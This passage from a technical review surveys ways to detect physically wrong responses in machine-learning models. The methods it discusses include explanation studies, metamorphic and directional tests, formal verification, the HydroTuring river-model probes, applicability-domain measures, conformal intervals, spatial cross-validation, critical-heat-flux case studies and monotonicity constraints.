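All these plots are easier to use when someone already has an input in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody does. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a false cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. In normal models trained for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

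One study tested three kinds of explanation, including heat maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly influenced a prediction. For hand X-rays with a tag, it measured how similar the heat maps were to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with identical maps scoring 1. Maps from a model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, but maps from a normal model still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the normal model was using the tag.

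The heat maps could not mark the tag in images that had none. Three of the four heat-map methods still produced rather different maps for the two models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, but this difference would be of little use to a developer who had only one model and did not know what a normal map should look like. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

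Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend each dog classifier. People who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4 to both the normal model and the faulty one, which relied on a cue. Those who saw one type of heat map, without a warning about possible cues, gave the normal model a median of 4 and the faulty model a 3. The maps may have made them a little more cautious, but they did not reject the faulty model. Among people who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance rejected it, with a median of 2.

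These results apply only partly to wrong physical relationships, because the false cues were shortcuts that a model should ignore altogether. The study also covered only images and did not test partial dependence, ALE or Shapley attributions. A developer whose model has a few dozen named inputs can at least look at the curve for each one, which is impossible with thousands of pixels.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation on this task. The two positions may be compatible, because a score can detect traces of the cue in an explanation that a person overlooks.

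More recent evidence is mixed. Delzer and Bender clustered a model's heat maps to find groups of images that the model treated differently. This worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small, so it is least dependable where data are sparse. But in their tests, methods that use explanations to correct a model generally did better than methods that do not, and the most consistent one trains the model on altered copies of its images.

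## Can tests that change one input at a time expose the fault?

Someone reading a plot of a model's response has to judge whether the curve looks wrong. In a *directional test*, the tester makes that judgement in advance. The tester takes a case, changes one input by a known amount and checks that the prediction moves the way it must. If the outcome should never fall as input j rises, the test on case i is

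f(x_ij + d, rest_i) − f(x_ij, rest_i) ≥ −τ, for d > 0,

where τ is a small tolerance. The left side is the learned response. An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and requires the difference to stay between −τ and τ.

A model that does not respond to the input still satisfies the inequality, because its output never falls. To detect this fault, which the apartment model has for heating, the tester has to replace −τ with a minimum change above zero.

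The formula does not use recorded outcomes, so a tester can apply it to cases that nobody has measured. It also gives a separate result for each pair of predictions, so opposite responses in two groups cannot cancel as they do in partial dependence. In the earlier example, where two inputs are equal in every record, the model 2x₂ − x₁ scores perfectly but fails a directional test on x₁ in every case.

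### From software testing to language models

The idea comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addressed programs whose answers nobody can easily check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, where a tester cannot tell whether the answer is right if the network is large. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the path passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total. A program that breaks either rule has an error, even if nobody knows the true distance.

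Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied such tests to language models using a tool called CheckList. In one test, they added negative phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. A model failed a case if its sentiment score became more positive by more than 0.1. Google's commercial model failed 34.6% of cases, Amazon's 5.0% and Microsoft's 0.8%. Of two research models, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on a standard benchmark (94.8% against 92.7%), yet it failed 13.2% of cases and BERT failed none. The benchmark did not consist of airline tweets, so unfamiliar text may explain some of RoBERTa's failures.

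CheckList also seems to help people find faults. In a user study, practitioners who had it found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

### When is the expectation itself wrong?

A failed test counts against the model only if the expected response is right. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception to the rule that more rain means more river flow. Flood waves travel faster in deeper water, so extra rain can bring a flood peak forward and leave less water in the river afterwards. The researchers consider the tests' main weakness to be their reliance on partly subjective expert judgement. Even so, the tests revealed that an accurate LSTM often predicted more flow in warm lowland rivers when the air warmed.

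Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, propose four conditions that a test must meet before anyone runs it:

- The expected relation has a basis in physics or in how the software works.
- The changed case still meets the assumptions behind the relation.
- The conditions at the edges of the simulated region still match after the change.
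- The tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.

Li, Yang and colleagues applied these conditions to networks that imitate simulations of fluid flow. For air moving around a wing, they rejected a test that assumes constant density, because the air in that task compresses. For flow past a cylinder, turning the channel upside down should turn the flow upside down too. One network had a typical error of about 2% for a single time step but missed this symmetry by roughly an order of magnitude. They report this result as a stress test rather than a proven violation, because the case only approximately meets the conditions for exact symmetry.

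### What does a run of passes prove?

Suppose that a share v of all possible test pairs would fail. The chance that n independent pairs all pass is (1 − v)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs fail. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes.

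The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the cases. If the only failures are the 28 in 5,000 pneumonia patients old enough to be affected by the drop in predicted risk, there is a 19% chance that 300 patients drawn at random would all pass. A tester who sets the age to 105 in every case would see the drop immediately. It therefore makes sense to run many of the tests in sparse regions and to calculate a separate bound for each region.

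The cases must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive hours from one building have similar weather and heating, so they may count as only a few separate tests.

### Proving the sign for every input

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied it to models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four inputs: groundwater depth g, distance ℓ to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), slope s and strength of shaking p. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk, so the requirement is

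f(g, ℓ, s, p₁) ≤ f(g, ℓ, s, p₂) for all g, ℓ, s and all p₁ ≤ p₂.

A program called a solver then either finds a counterexample, which is a pair that breaks the rule, or proves that none exists. This works for decision trees because a tree divides the inputs into a finite number of boxes and makes one prediction for each.

Take an invented model with two trees. The first adds 1 to the score if shaking exceeds 0.40 g (g here is the acceleration due to gravity). The second subtracts 1.5 if shaking exceeds 0.42 g and the site is over 2 km from a free face. There are only six boxes to compare:

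| Distance | Shaking up to 0.40 g | 0.40 to 0.42 g | Above 0.42 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 km | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Over 2 km | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The score falls in the second row, so a site 2.5 km away is a counterexample when shaking rises from 0.41 to 0.43 g. Real models have far more boxes. A model with 100 thresholds for each of four inputs has about 104 million, so a solver has to use logic to rule out large groups of them.

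Kumar found that an XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy broke the shaking rule and three others. One of those three is that the model should not predict sliding at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g. Only four of the 7,291 sites meet that description. A random sample of 300 sites would have an 85% chance of including none of them, whereas the solver covers the whole region.

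A solver also does not depend on step size. Kumar recounts that Hsiao and colleagues found a dip near 0.42 g in an additive model's curve for shaking. A directional test that compared 0.35 with 0.55 g could miss such a dip and pass. Shapley attributions could also mislead, because in some of the counterexamples the input responsible for the violation ranked last of the four in importance.

For ReLU networks, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses an optimisation solver to check whether the prediction ever falls as an input rises. The solver represents each unit as on or off and searches the network's linear pieces for one with a negative slope. If there is none, the prediction never falls. But 100 units have up to 2^100 on-off patterns, so the search can become very slow. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses the counterexamples to correct a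 network's predictions as the network makes them.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is as computationally hard as certifying robustness, that is, proving that small changes to an input cannot change the decision. The same solvers therefore work for both. The problem is harder for networks with sigmoid units, where it is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. This explains why existing checkers either handle only piecewise-linear models or sometimes return no answer. An LSTM's gates are sigmoids, so river models that use LSTMs are among the harder cases.

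A proof also covers only the written requirement. Kumar's thresholds are engineering judgements for Christchurch. A model that ignores shaking completely would satisfy the shaking rule. If the permitted range includes impossible combinations of inputs, the counterexample may describe a site that cannot exist. The solver also needs access to the model's internal structure, which a developer may not want to share.

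### Physics probes for river models

HydroTuring, the set of tests that the leaking river example came from, needs only a model's outputs. Li and colleagues built it from 37 *physics probes*, each a controlled experiment with a pass or fail criterion taken from one physical law. Twenty-four probes test the conservation of mass, 7 test that of energy and 6 test that of momentum.

Eighteen probes compare two or more runs that differ in one respect. One probe runs a model twice on the same weather, except that the second run adds a 120 mm storm on a single day. Runoff, the water that drains from the land into the river, must not be lower in the second run than in the first on any later day. Checking one run at a time would miss a model that ignores an input, because its water can still add up correctly.

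The model runs in a sealed container without network access. It receives the weather and a description of the river basin, but not the tolerances or the code that checks its results. The program generates the weather from a random seed at test time, so a model cannot memorise a fixed set of cases. Most probes use three or five seeds, and the model must pass on every seed.

Li and colleagues also tested their probes on reference models that they wrote or collected: 18 that obey the relevant law exactly and 59 that each contain a deliberate defect. They included a probe only if its exact models passed and each broken model failed the criterion meant to catch it. For instance, one broken model sets its stored water to whatever value balances the budget, so it passes a simple accounting check but fails a check on how much water the soil can hold.

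These models also help set the tolerances. For the ten-year water budget, the exact models' errors were essentially zero, the largest error in any evaluated model was 2.5% of precipitation, and the leaking model lost 15%. The 5% limit therefore separates the leaking model from all the others. Any limit between 2.6% and 15% would do the same.

The evidence from a few seeds is weaker. A broken model that caps runoff at 25 mm a day passed the extreme-rain probe on four of ten seeds. Three seeds chosen at random from those ten would all miss the defect only 3% of the time. But for an unknown defect, by the exact formula above, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63%, and five passes only those above 45%. One seed can cover years of weather, so it tests more than a single pair, but a few seeds could easily miss a defect that appears only in unusual weather.

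### How 32 models did

The 37 probes and 32 models make 1,184 combinations, with 474 passes, 131 failures and 579 that HydroTuring could not score. In 499 of the unscored cases, the model did not output a quantity that the probe needs, such as evaporation. In the other 80, the model's time step or an input did not match the probe's. The results are mostly about water, because over 80% of the energy and momentum combinations have no score.

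| Models | Passed | Scored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 exact references | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| 22 process-based models | 302 | 398 | 76% |
| 7 AI-based models | 98 | 133 | 74% |
| – 5 versions of a mass-conserving network | 78 | 101 | 77% |
| – 1 network with a built-in river model | 15 | 21 | 71% |
| – 1 LSTM | 5 | 11 | 45% |

Process-based models use equations for the movement of water. Li and colleagues conclude from the shares of 76% and 74% that the class of a model does not predict its physical consistency. The result does show that models with these equations can still be physically inconsistent. But the AI share comes mostly from five versions of one network with conservation built in. The only model without built-in physics, an LSTM, passed fewer than half of its 11 probes, and one model tested on so few probes is too little evidence to rank the classes.

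The failures came from impossible amounts of water in storage, too much evaporation and wrong responses to changed inputs. No model failed because its water budget did not add up over the whole record. One probe, which withdraws 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, accounts for 22 of the 131 failures. In that probe, 20 of the 27 scored models showed no change at all.

### The flood-forecasting LSTM

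The LSTM belongs to the line of models behind the global flood forecasts that Nearing and colleagues published in 2024, and its trained weights are public. It reports only runoff and river discharge, so 26 probes do not apply. It failed six of the other 11:

| Experiment | Requirement | LSTM's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% (35 of 526 mm) | Fail |
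| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Runoff is never lower afterwards | Falls 0.18 mm a day below the original run | Fail |
| Two years without rain | Runoff declines | Stays near 0.3 mm a day | Fail |
| Air 3 °C warmer | Runoff falls by at least 10% of the added evaporative demand | 8.8% | Fail |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total runoff changes by at most 5% of that rain | Falls by 8.4% | Fail |
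| Same weather in hourly and daily steps | Runoff differs by at most 10% of precipitation | 73.8% | Fail |
| Storm added on a later day | Nothing changes before the storm | No change | Pass |
| Constant rain for three years | Runoff settles | Settles at 0.63 mm a day | Pass |
| Ten years of generated weather | Runoff is between 12% and 105% of the rain | 34% | Pass |
| 60 mm storm on a wetter basin | At least 1.2 mm more runoff | 16.4 mm more | Pass |
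| Basin ten times larger | Same depth of runoff | Same | Pass |

The extreme-rain failure is the most serious for a flood model. The soil in the test basin can hold 320 mm, so it could not absorb 526 mm of added rain even if it started dry. An exact model returned between 56% and 100% of the added rain as runoff. The LSTM's small response fits Baste and colleagues' finding that such networks' predictions level off in extreme rain.

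The LSTM's predicted drop in runoff after a storm is small, but it has the wrong sign. The exception that Reichert and colleagues describe, an earlier flood peak, probably does not explain it, because that effect requires the flood wave to travel some distance and the test basin covers only 250 square kilometres. Of the 28 models with a score, 8 failed the same probe.

Over the rainless years, the LSTM predicts about 220 mm of flow in total. The soil could supply that much water, but the predicted flow stays steady when it should shrink as the soil drains. Li and colleagues attribute this to a minimum flow that the network learned from its training basins.

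The other three failures are weaker evidence against the network. Warming correctly lowered runoff on all five seeds, but by slightly too little on three. The response was stronger when the researchers also updated the basin's climate description, so the network's sensitivity to climate depends partly on that description. The network failed the test of changing snow to rain by a fairly small margin. Hourly and daily runs differed greatly because the network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats each hourly rate as a daily total. This would matter to someone who feeds it hourly data, but it reveals little about what the network learned from daily records.

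Some of the tests were easy to pass. For example, an LSTM processes the weather data in time order, so it cannot respond to a storm that has not happened yet.

### Conserving mass is not enough

The five mass-conserving networks are versions of one network saved at different points during training. Their water budgets closed to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each version failed two to six other probes. In one version, doubling a storm increased runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. This does not violate conservation, because the extra water can come out of storage, but it is not a believable response. The same version predicted 2.3 mm less runoff from a 60 mm storm when the basin was wetter.

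More training did not help. The model failed two probes after 27 passes through the training data and six after 2,707 passes. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could use the probes to choose among versions saved during training. This seems sensible, but developers would then need different probes for the final test, just as someone who tunes a model on held-out data needs fresh data afterwards.

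The network with a built-in river model, dhbv2, failed six probes. When snow was changed to rain, its predicted runoff dropped by 34.8% of that rain, far more than the LSTM's did. It also predicted less runoff when rain was added.

### Broken physics or unfamiliar input?

Most of the probes use one invented basin and invented weather, so Li and colleagues know the right answer. They acknowledge, however, that they cannot always tell whether a model violates physics or has received input unlike its training data. The LSTM normally takes some inputs that the probes do not supply, such as air pressure and net radiation. The researchers calculated these from the invented weather and set some of the basin's characteristics to the training average.

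The distinction matters less for using the model than for repairing it. A storm ten times the largest is unfamiliar by design, but a model that absorbs the water is unsafe for forecasting such a storm, whatever the reason. A model that fails only in the artificial basin, however, may need no repair for use in real ones. Li and colleagues plan to run the probes with real basins and generated weather, which would remove part of the ambiguity.

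The *adapter*, the short program that translates between HydroTuring and a model, can also change the verdict. In an early run of dhbv2, the adapter had to supply a value for climate seasonality because the probe does not provide one. One reasonable choice changed the relative variability of runoff from 1.1 to 0.07 and reversed two verdicts. A failure can therefore come from the adapter as well as the model, so rerunning the test with other plausible settings is worthwhile before attributing the failure to the model.

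Finally, developers can tune a model to the tests. The tolerances are hidden from the model while it runs, but the code is public, so anyone can read the rules and train a model to satisfy them. The weather is newly randomised, so a model can't memorise the cases, but it can still learn the rule. Learning the rule everywhere is just good training, but a model could also learn to pass only in the one invented basin. An evaluator can guard against this by adding private probes and checking the measured values for models that only just pass. Li and colleagues describe the public set as a quick check before deployment, not a certificate.

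## Can we tell where a model has too little data to be trusted?

A model can fail a physics probe simply because the input is unlike its training data. Developers can check for unfamiliar input separately by measuring how far a new case lies from the training cases, having the model predict a range instead of a single value, or testing it on whole regions or groups of cases withheld from training.

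### Distance from the training cases

Checking the range of each input separately misses new combinations. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a distance that takes all the inputs together. They designed it for environmental maps, where a model learns from a few sites and then predicts for a whole continent. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the training average from each input and divide by its standard deviation.
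2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model, such as the increase in squared error when someone shuffles that input's values.
3. Find the straight-line distance from the new case to its nearest training case.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training cases. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
5. Calculate the index for each training case too, ignoring neighbours in the same fold (the group of cases that cross-validation holds back together). The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold.

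The *area of applicability* contains every case whose index does not exceed the threshold. Suppose that a model has two inputs with importances of 2 and 1, and that a new case differs from its nearest training case by 0.6 standard deviations in the first and 0.5 in the second. The distance is

√((2 × 0.6)² + (1 × 0.5)²) = 1.3.

If training cases are 2.6 apart on average, the index is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the new case would be outside the area.

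Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after simulating 972 mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. With this threshold, the average error inside the area was almost the same as the cross-validation error. In one task, a random forest learned an outcome between 0 and 1 from 50 sites. Its cross-validation error was 0.08, and its true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. (*waywiser* (2023), a software package, gives a later version of the threshold: the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.)

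The simulated outcomes depended entirely on the inputs, so missing data caused most of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error in noisier problems. They point out that a single isolated training case can make its surroundings look well covered. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts how many training cases lie within the threshold distance.

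Another problem is that the importance weights come from the model being checked. The apartment model hardly responded to heating, so heating would get a weight near zero. A freezing day with the heating off would then count as similar to the training data, although the records contain few such days. Weights set by someone who knows the physics would avoid this. Meyer and Pebesma mention expert weights, but for planning where to sample before a model exists.

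Askanazi and Grinberg, who found that errors grew with sparsity in 11 of 12 datasets, use every training case instead of only the nearest. Their sampling distance for case i is

D_i = 1 / Σ(1/d_ij),

where d_ij is the distance to training case j. One training case at a distance of 2 gives D = 2, and four at that distance give D = 0.5. Before measuring distances, they transform the inputs to remove the correlations between them and weight them by importance. In four of the datasets, distance had little or no relation to error without these steps and a strong one with them.

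Askanazi and Grinberg divided the test cases into ten equal groups by sampling distance. In the four datasets they examined most closely, all the outliers were in the two sparsest groups, even though distances there were only two to three times those in the two densest. They suggest trying several types of model to find out whether a large error in a dense group comes from poor inputs or a rigid model. If all the models make the same error, missing information is the likelier cause. Askanazi and Grinberg's transformation becomes too slow for very large datasets.

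### Ranges instead of single predictions

A Gaussian process, which predicts from a weighted combination of nearby records, also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. With one noise-free record at a distance r and the usual choice of k from earlier, it is

s·√(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)),

where s is the spread the model assumes before it has any data and ℓ is the length scale. It is zero at the record, 0.80s at one length scale and 0.99s at two. The recorded outcome does not appear in the formula, so for a given s and ℓ this is another measure of distance.

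A Gaussian process's uncertainty range can widen where data are sparse and still understate the error. In the earlier example of y = x², the records stop at x = 3. Beyond that, the prediction returns towards y = 3, while the true value at x = 6 is 36. If s is set to 2.7, the standard deviation of the recorded outcomes, the true value is about 12 standard deviations from the prediction. Fitting s and ℓ to the data may give a wider range, but the data cannot show how the curve continues past x = 3.

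An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on different samples or with different random seeds, and the spread of their predictions is used to estimate uncertainty. The spread doesn't reveal errors that the models share. Every decision tree in the x² example predicts just under 9 at x = 6, so a forest of them has little spread there. In Meyer and Pebesma's task with 50 sites, the spread among the forest's 500 trees did not match the map of true errors. The dissimilarity index did much better, and its correlation with the size of the error was 0.71.

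*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a prediction interval from the model's errors on cases it was not trained on. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 such cases. For a 95% interval, the method sorts the 300 errors by size and extends the interval above and below each new prediction by the 286th smallest. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the 300, its error is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the order, so the interval contains the true value with a probability of 286/301, or about 95%.

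This guarantee holds for any type of model and any error distribution, but only on average over all cases. If 99% of cases lie in a dense region and 1% in a sparse one, intervals that cover 96% of the dense cases and none of the sparse ones still cover 95% overall. An adaptive version trains a second model to predict the size of the error and widens the interval where it expects larger errors, but this model also has few cases to learn from in a sparse region.

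### Withholding whole regions

Ordinary cross-validation divides the cases into folds at random and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. *Blocked* cross-validation puts all the cases from one region, site or cluster into the same fold, so it tests the model on places that are not in the training data.

The difference was large for maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees above the ground. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, trained a random forest on inventories of central African forests that cover 11.8 million trees. It predicted the biomass of one-kilometre squares from satellite images, climate, soil and terrain. The researchers tested it on random folds and on 44 clusters of squares, each at most 150 km across:

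| Test | R-squared | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

The researchers then tested single squares after removing every training square within a chosen radius of the test square. R-squared, the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass, dropped to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost to zero beyond 100 km. They excluded test squares with any input outside the range of the remaining training data, so out-of-range inputs do not explain the drop, although new combinations of inputs might contribute.

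A model given only latitude and longitude did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the original model mostly used its inputs to identify a square's location. Those inputs were enough to locate a square to within about 25 km, and nearby forests have similar biomass. A plot of the original model's response to rainfall would therefore reveal little about how rain affects forests, even though the model had a respectable R-squared.

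Critics say that spatial validation is too pessimistic. Map users usually want to know the average error, and many unsampled squares are close to sampled ones, so a test at 100 km understates the model's accuracy for those squares. If the sites are a random sample of the mapped area, randomly held-out sites give a fair estimate of the average error. This objection is sound, but it applies less well to the African forests, because the inventories came from logging concessions and left large areas without data.

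An experiment by Meyer and Pebesma suggests that random and clustered cross-validation can each estimate error accurately, but for different areas. They simulated 500 training sites in 50 clusters. Cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 with random folds and 0.039 with whole clusters withheld. Random folds also gave a lower threshold for the dissimilarity index, and therefore a smaller area of applicability. The true error was 0.024 in that area and 0.043 in the larger area obtained by withholding clusters. A developer should therefore withhold test cases that are about as far from the training data as the cases the model will have to predict.

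### The boiling limit in reactors

Researchers have tried several of these methods on a large public dataset from nuclear engineering. Boiling water carries heat away from a reactor's fuel rods efficiently up to a limit, the *critical heat flux*. A rod that exceeds this limit can no longer pass its heat efficiently to the water and may fail (Alsafadi, Akins and Wu, 2025, *Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy*). Vapour can cut the rod's surface off from the liquid (departure from nucleate boiling), or the film of liquid on the surface can disappear (dryout).

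The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published 24,579 measurements of this limit, all from vertical, evenly heated tubes. They come from 59 sources spanning about 60 years. Engineers built a widely used lookup table from the same data in 2006. Cazzola and colleagues removed doubtful records and trained a network on most of the remaining 22,872. The network's typical error on held-out cases was 10.1%, compared with 36% for the lookup table on the benchmark data.

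Their coverage-oriented method trains a network to give a prediction, a lower bound and an upper bound together. It minimises

γ × prediction error + (1 − γ) × (average width of the bounds + penalty),

where γ sets the balance between the two parts. The penalty is zero if at least 95% of the recorded values in a training batch lie between the bounds, and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. The bounds contained 96.0% of held-out values and ran, on average, from 19% below the prediction to 29% above it. A version with separate output branches was less reliable and put the upper bound below its own prediction in 2.6% of cases.

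The bounds were widest at intermediate steam content, where one boiling mechanism replaces the other. Cazzola and colleagues take this as evidence that training for coverage teaches the network about the physical regimes. However, adaptive conformal prediction also gave wide bounds in this region when applied to an ordinary network, and the network trained for coverage was no more accurate than the ordinary one (both had an error of 10.1%). Training for coverage produces useful bounds, but these results are weak evidence that it teaches the network better physics.

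Wide bounds can come from noisy measurements rather than too little data. Another version of the network separated measurement noise from uncertainty about the model's parameters. The noise was about 8.6% and the parameter uncertainty 2.2%, so more measurements of the same kind would narrow the bounds only slightly.

Cazzola and colleagues chose their test cases at random within each source, so the test and training cases came from the same experiments. Good coverage on those test cases is weak evidence of good coverage on a new kind of equipment.

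### From tubes to rod bundles

Real reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between them. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, applied networks trained on tube data to 4,863 experiments on square bundles without retraining them. A simulation program supplied the local water conditions in each bundle.

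The researchers first measured how far the bundles were from the tube data used for training. About 67% of the bundles had every input within its training range. Only 49% were inside the convex hull of the tube data, the smallest region without dents that encloses it, and this share fell to 36% when the networks also used the heated length. The median distance from a bundle to its nearest tube case was 0.692, about 29 times the median distance between neighbouring tube cases (0.024).

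Channel diameter contributed most to the distance. Its meaning also changes, from the physical width of a tube to an equivalent value for the gap between rods in a bundle. A distance measure compares only the numbers, so it cannot detect a change in meaning when the values match.

Median errors rose for every model, including the lookup table:

| Model | Tubes | Bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% |
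| Network, local conditions only | 7.6% | 20.2% |
| Network correcting the lookup table, local conditions only | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Network, with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% |
| Network correcting the lookup table, with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% |

The tube errors for networks are averages over 20 training runs. The most accurate model on tubes ranked fourth of the five on bundles, so the tube score was a poor guide to which network to use. All four networks still had lower median errors than the lookup table. Another network, not shown in the table here, used only local conditions to correct an older formula and did worse than the lookup table, with an error of 28.7%.

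Distance from the training data is therefore a reason to expect larger errors, but not always a reason to prefer the older method. Furlong and colleagues did not report whether the most distant bundles had the largest errors. Some of the extra error probably came from the simulation program, since in one example changing only its coefficient for mixing between channels shifted the calculated safety margin by more than 45%. All the models tended to predict too low a limit, which is safer than predicting one that is too high.

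### Does the benchmark check for unphysical trends?

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs a benchmark on critical heat flux. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, list four tasks in the benchmark's first phase: choosing inputs, building models, evaluating them with uncertainty estimates, and predicting withheld data. The list does not name a test of whether predictions move in the right direction when an input changes, though the evaluation task could include one. The second phase adds more complex shapes and heating patterns.

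Furlong and colleagues break their errors down by pressure, flow, temperature and steam content, but they do not vary the inputs one at a time. A directional test on outlet steam content would need care because that value comes from a heat balance that includes the critical heat flux. Changing the steam content while holding the tube, pressure and flow fixed implies that the water enters at a different temperature, so the tester has to work out the expected response to that change.

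Bourisaw and colleagues also trained a network on evenly heated tubes and tested it on 888 cases with uneven heating. It was fairly accurate on evenly heated cases held out from training but much less accurate on the uneven ones. These calculations predate corrections to the data. The network had no input for the heating pattern, and the two sets covered almost the same range of pressures and flows. A distance measure based on the network's inputs could easily have placed many of the uneven cases close to the training data, because those inputs did not include the heating pattern.

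### When the misleading region is dense

Selection on outcomes is harder still to detect, because the region where it distorts the relationship may contain plenty of cases. In the earlier example, Y = 0.3X + e, the data contain only cases with X + Y above 0, and the fitted slope is −0.21. With 10,000 such cases, each of the methods gives false reassurance:

- *Distance.* About 47 training cases lie within 0.05 of x = −1, so this value looks familiar, although only about 10% of the population there passed the filter.
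- *Ensembles.* Lines fitted to resampled versions of the data nearly all have slopes between −0.23 and −0.19. They agree closely on the wrong sign.
- *Conformal intervals.* A 95% interval around the line contains 95% of new cases that pass the filter, but only about 48% of those that do not, or about 72% of the whole population.
- *Blocked cross-validation.* Every block has passed through the same filter, so the wrong line predicts well in all of them.

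Blocking helps only if the bias differs between blocks. Suppose one hospital in the pneumonia records had not sent its asthmatics to intensive care. A model trained on the other hospitals would have predicted too few deaths among its asthmatics, and withholding that hospital for testing could have exposed the error.

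## Does building known relationships into a model remove the fault?

If every case has passed through the same filter, no test on those cases will reveal the filter. But developers often already know some of the relationships, such as that heating warms a room. They can penalise or forbid responses that contradict these relationships during training, or correct them by hand afterwards. They can also give some cases more weight or collect new ones.

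### Penalising the wrong response

A penalty adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises. If the outcome should rise with an input, the total is

squared error + λ × average of max(0, −slope),

where the slope is the learned response to a small change at each training case, and λ sets how much a violation counts against accuracy.

The penalty is zero for a slope of zero as well as for any positive slope. In the earlier X + Y example, the true slope is 0.3, but the filter makes the fitted slope −0.21. As λ grows, the slope that minimises the total loss rises until it reaches zero, when λ is about 0.26. Increasing λ further cannot bring the slope to 0.3, because any positive slope would fit the filtered data worse without reducing the penalty.

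This may be why the penalty in the apartment study shrank the network's responses to heating but left just as many of them negative, even though Di Natale and colleagues set λ to 100. To save computing time, they also applied the penalty only to the temperature at the end of the three days.

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, propose a penalty that compares a network's predictions with a straight line fitted to those same predictions. The penalty cannot distinguish a rising relationship from a falling one because it depends only on the product of the input and the line's slope. If the input changes sign, the slope does too, so the product stays the same.

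Salim and colleagues tested the penalty on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago. Their table shows that at least one value of λ reduced the squared error in 19 of 20 cases, though they write that this happened in all of them. This is weak evidence that the penalty helps, because in each case they compared the best of five values of λ with a single run without the penalty. If the penalty had no effect and results varied only by chance, the best of five runs would still have a lower error than the single run five times in six.

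### Guaranteeing the sign

A *monotone constraint* prevents a model from learning a relationship with the wrong sign. Suppose that a boosted-tree model must never predict a lower risk when an earthquake shakes the ground harder. The training program rejects any split on shaking that would give the stronger side a lower score. It also keeps the scores of later branches at or below the midpoint of the two sides' scores on the weaker side, and at or above it on the stronger side, so that splits on other inputs cannot undo the order. No tree's score can then fall as shaking increases, so the model's prediction, which is based on the sum of those scores, cannot fall either.

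The constraint holds for every combination of inputs, including those with no data, but it still permits a flat response. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, designed a network that must respond to heating. It predicts a room's temperature as the sum of two parts, T = D + E, which it updates every 15 minutes:

D_{k+1} = D_k + f(D_k, sunlight, time),
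E_{k+1} = E_k + a·u_k − b·(T_k − T_outside) − c·(T_k − T_next room).

Here f is a neural network and u is the heating power. Cooling counts as negative power and has its own coefficient instead of a. Training fits a, b and c together with the weights of f.

The network f never receives the heating power, so it cannot learn a response to it. An extra unit of heat raises the next temperature by a, and a fraction b + c of the extra warmth then escapes at each step. After j steps, the increase is

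a·(1 − b − c)^(j−1).

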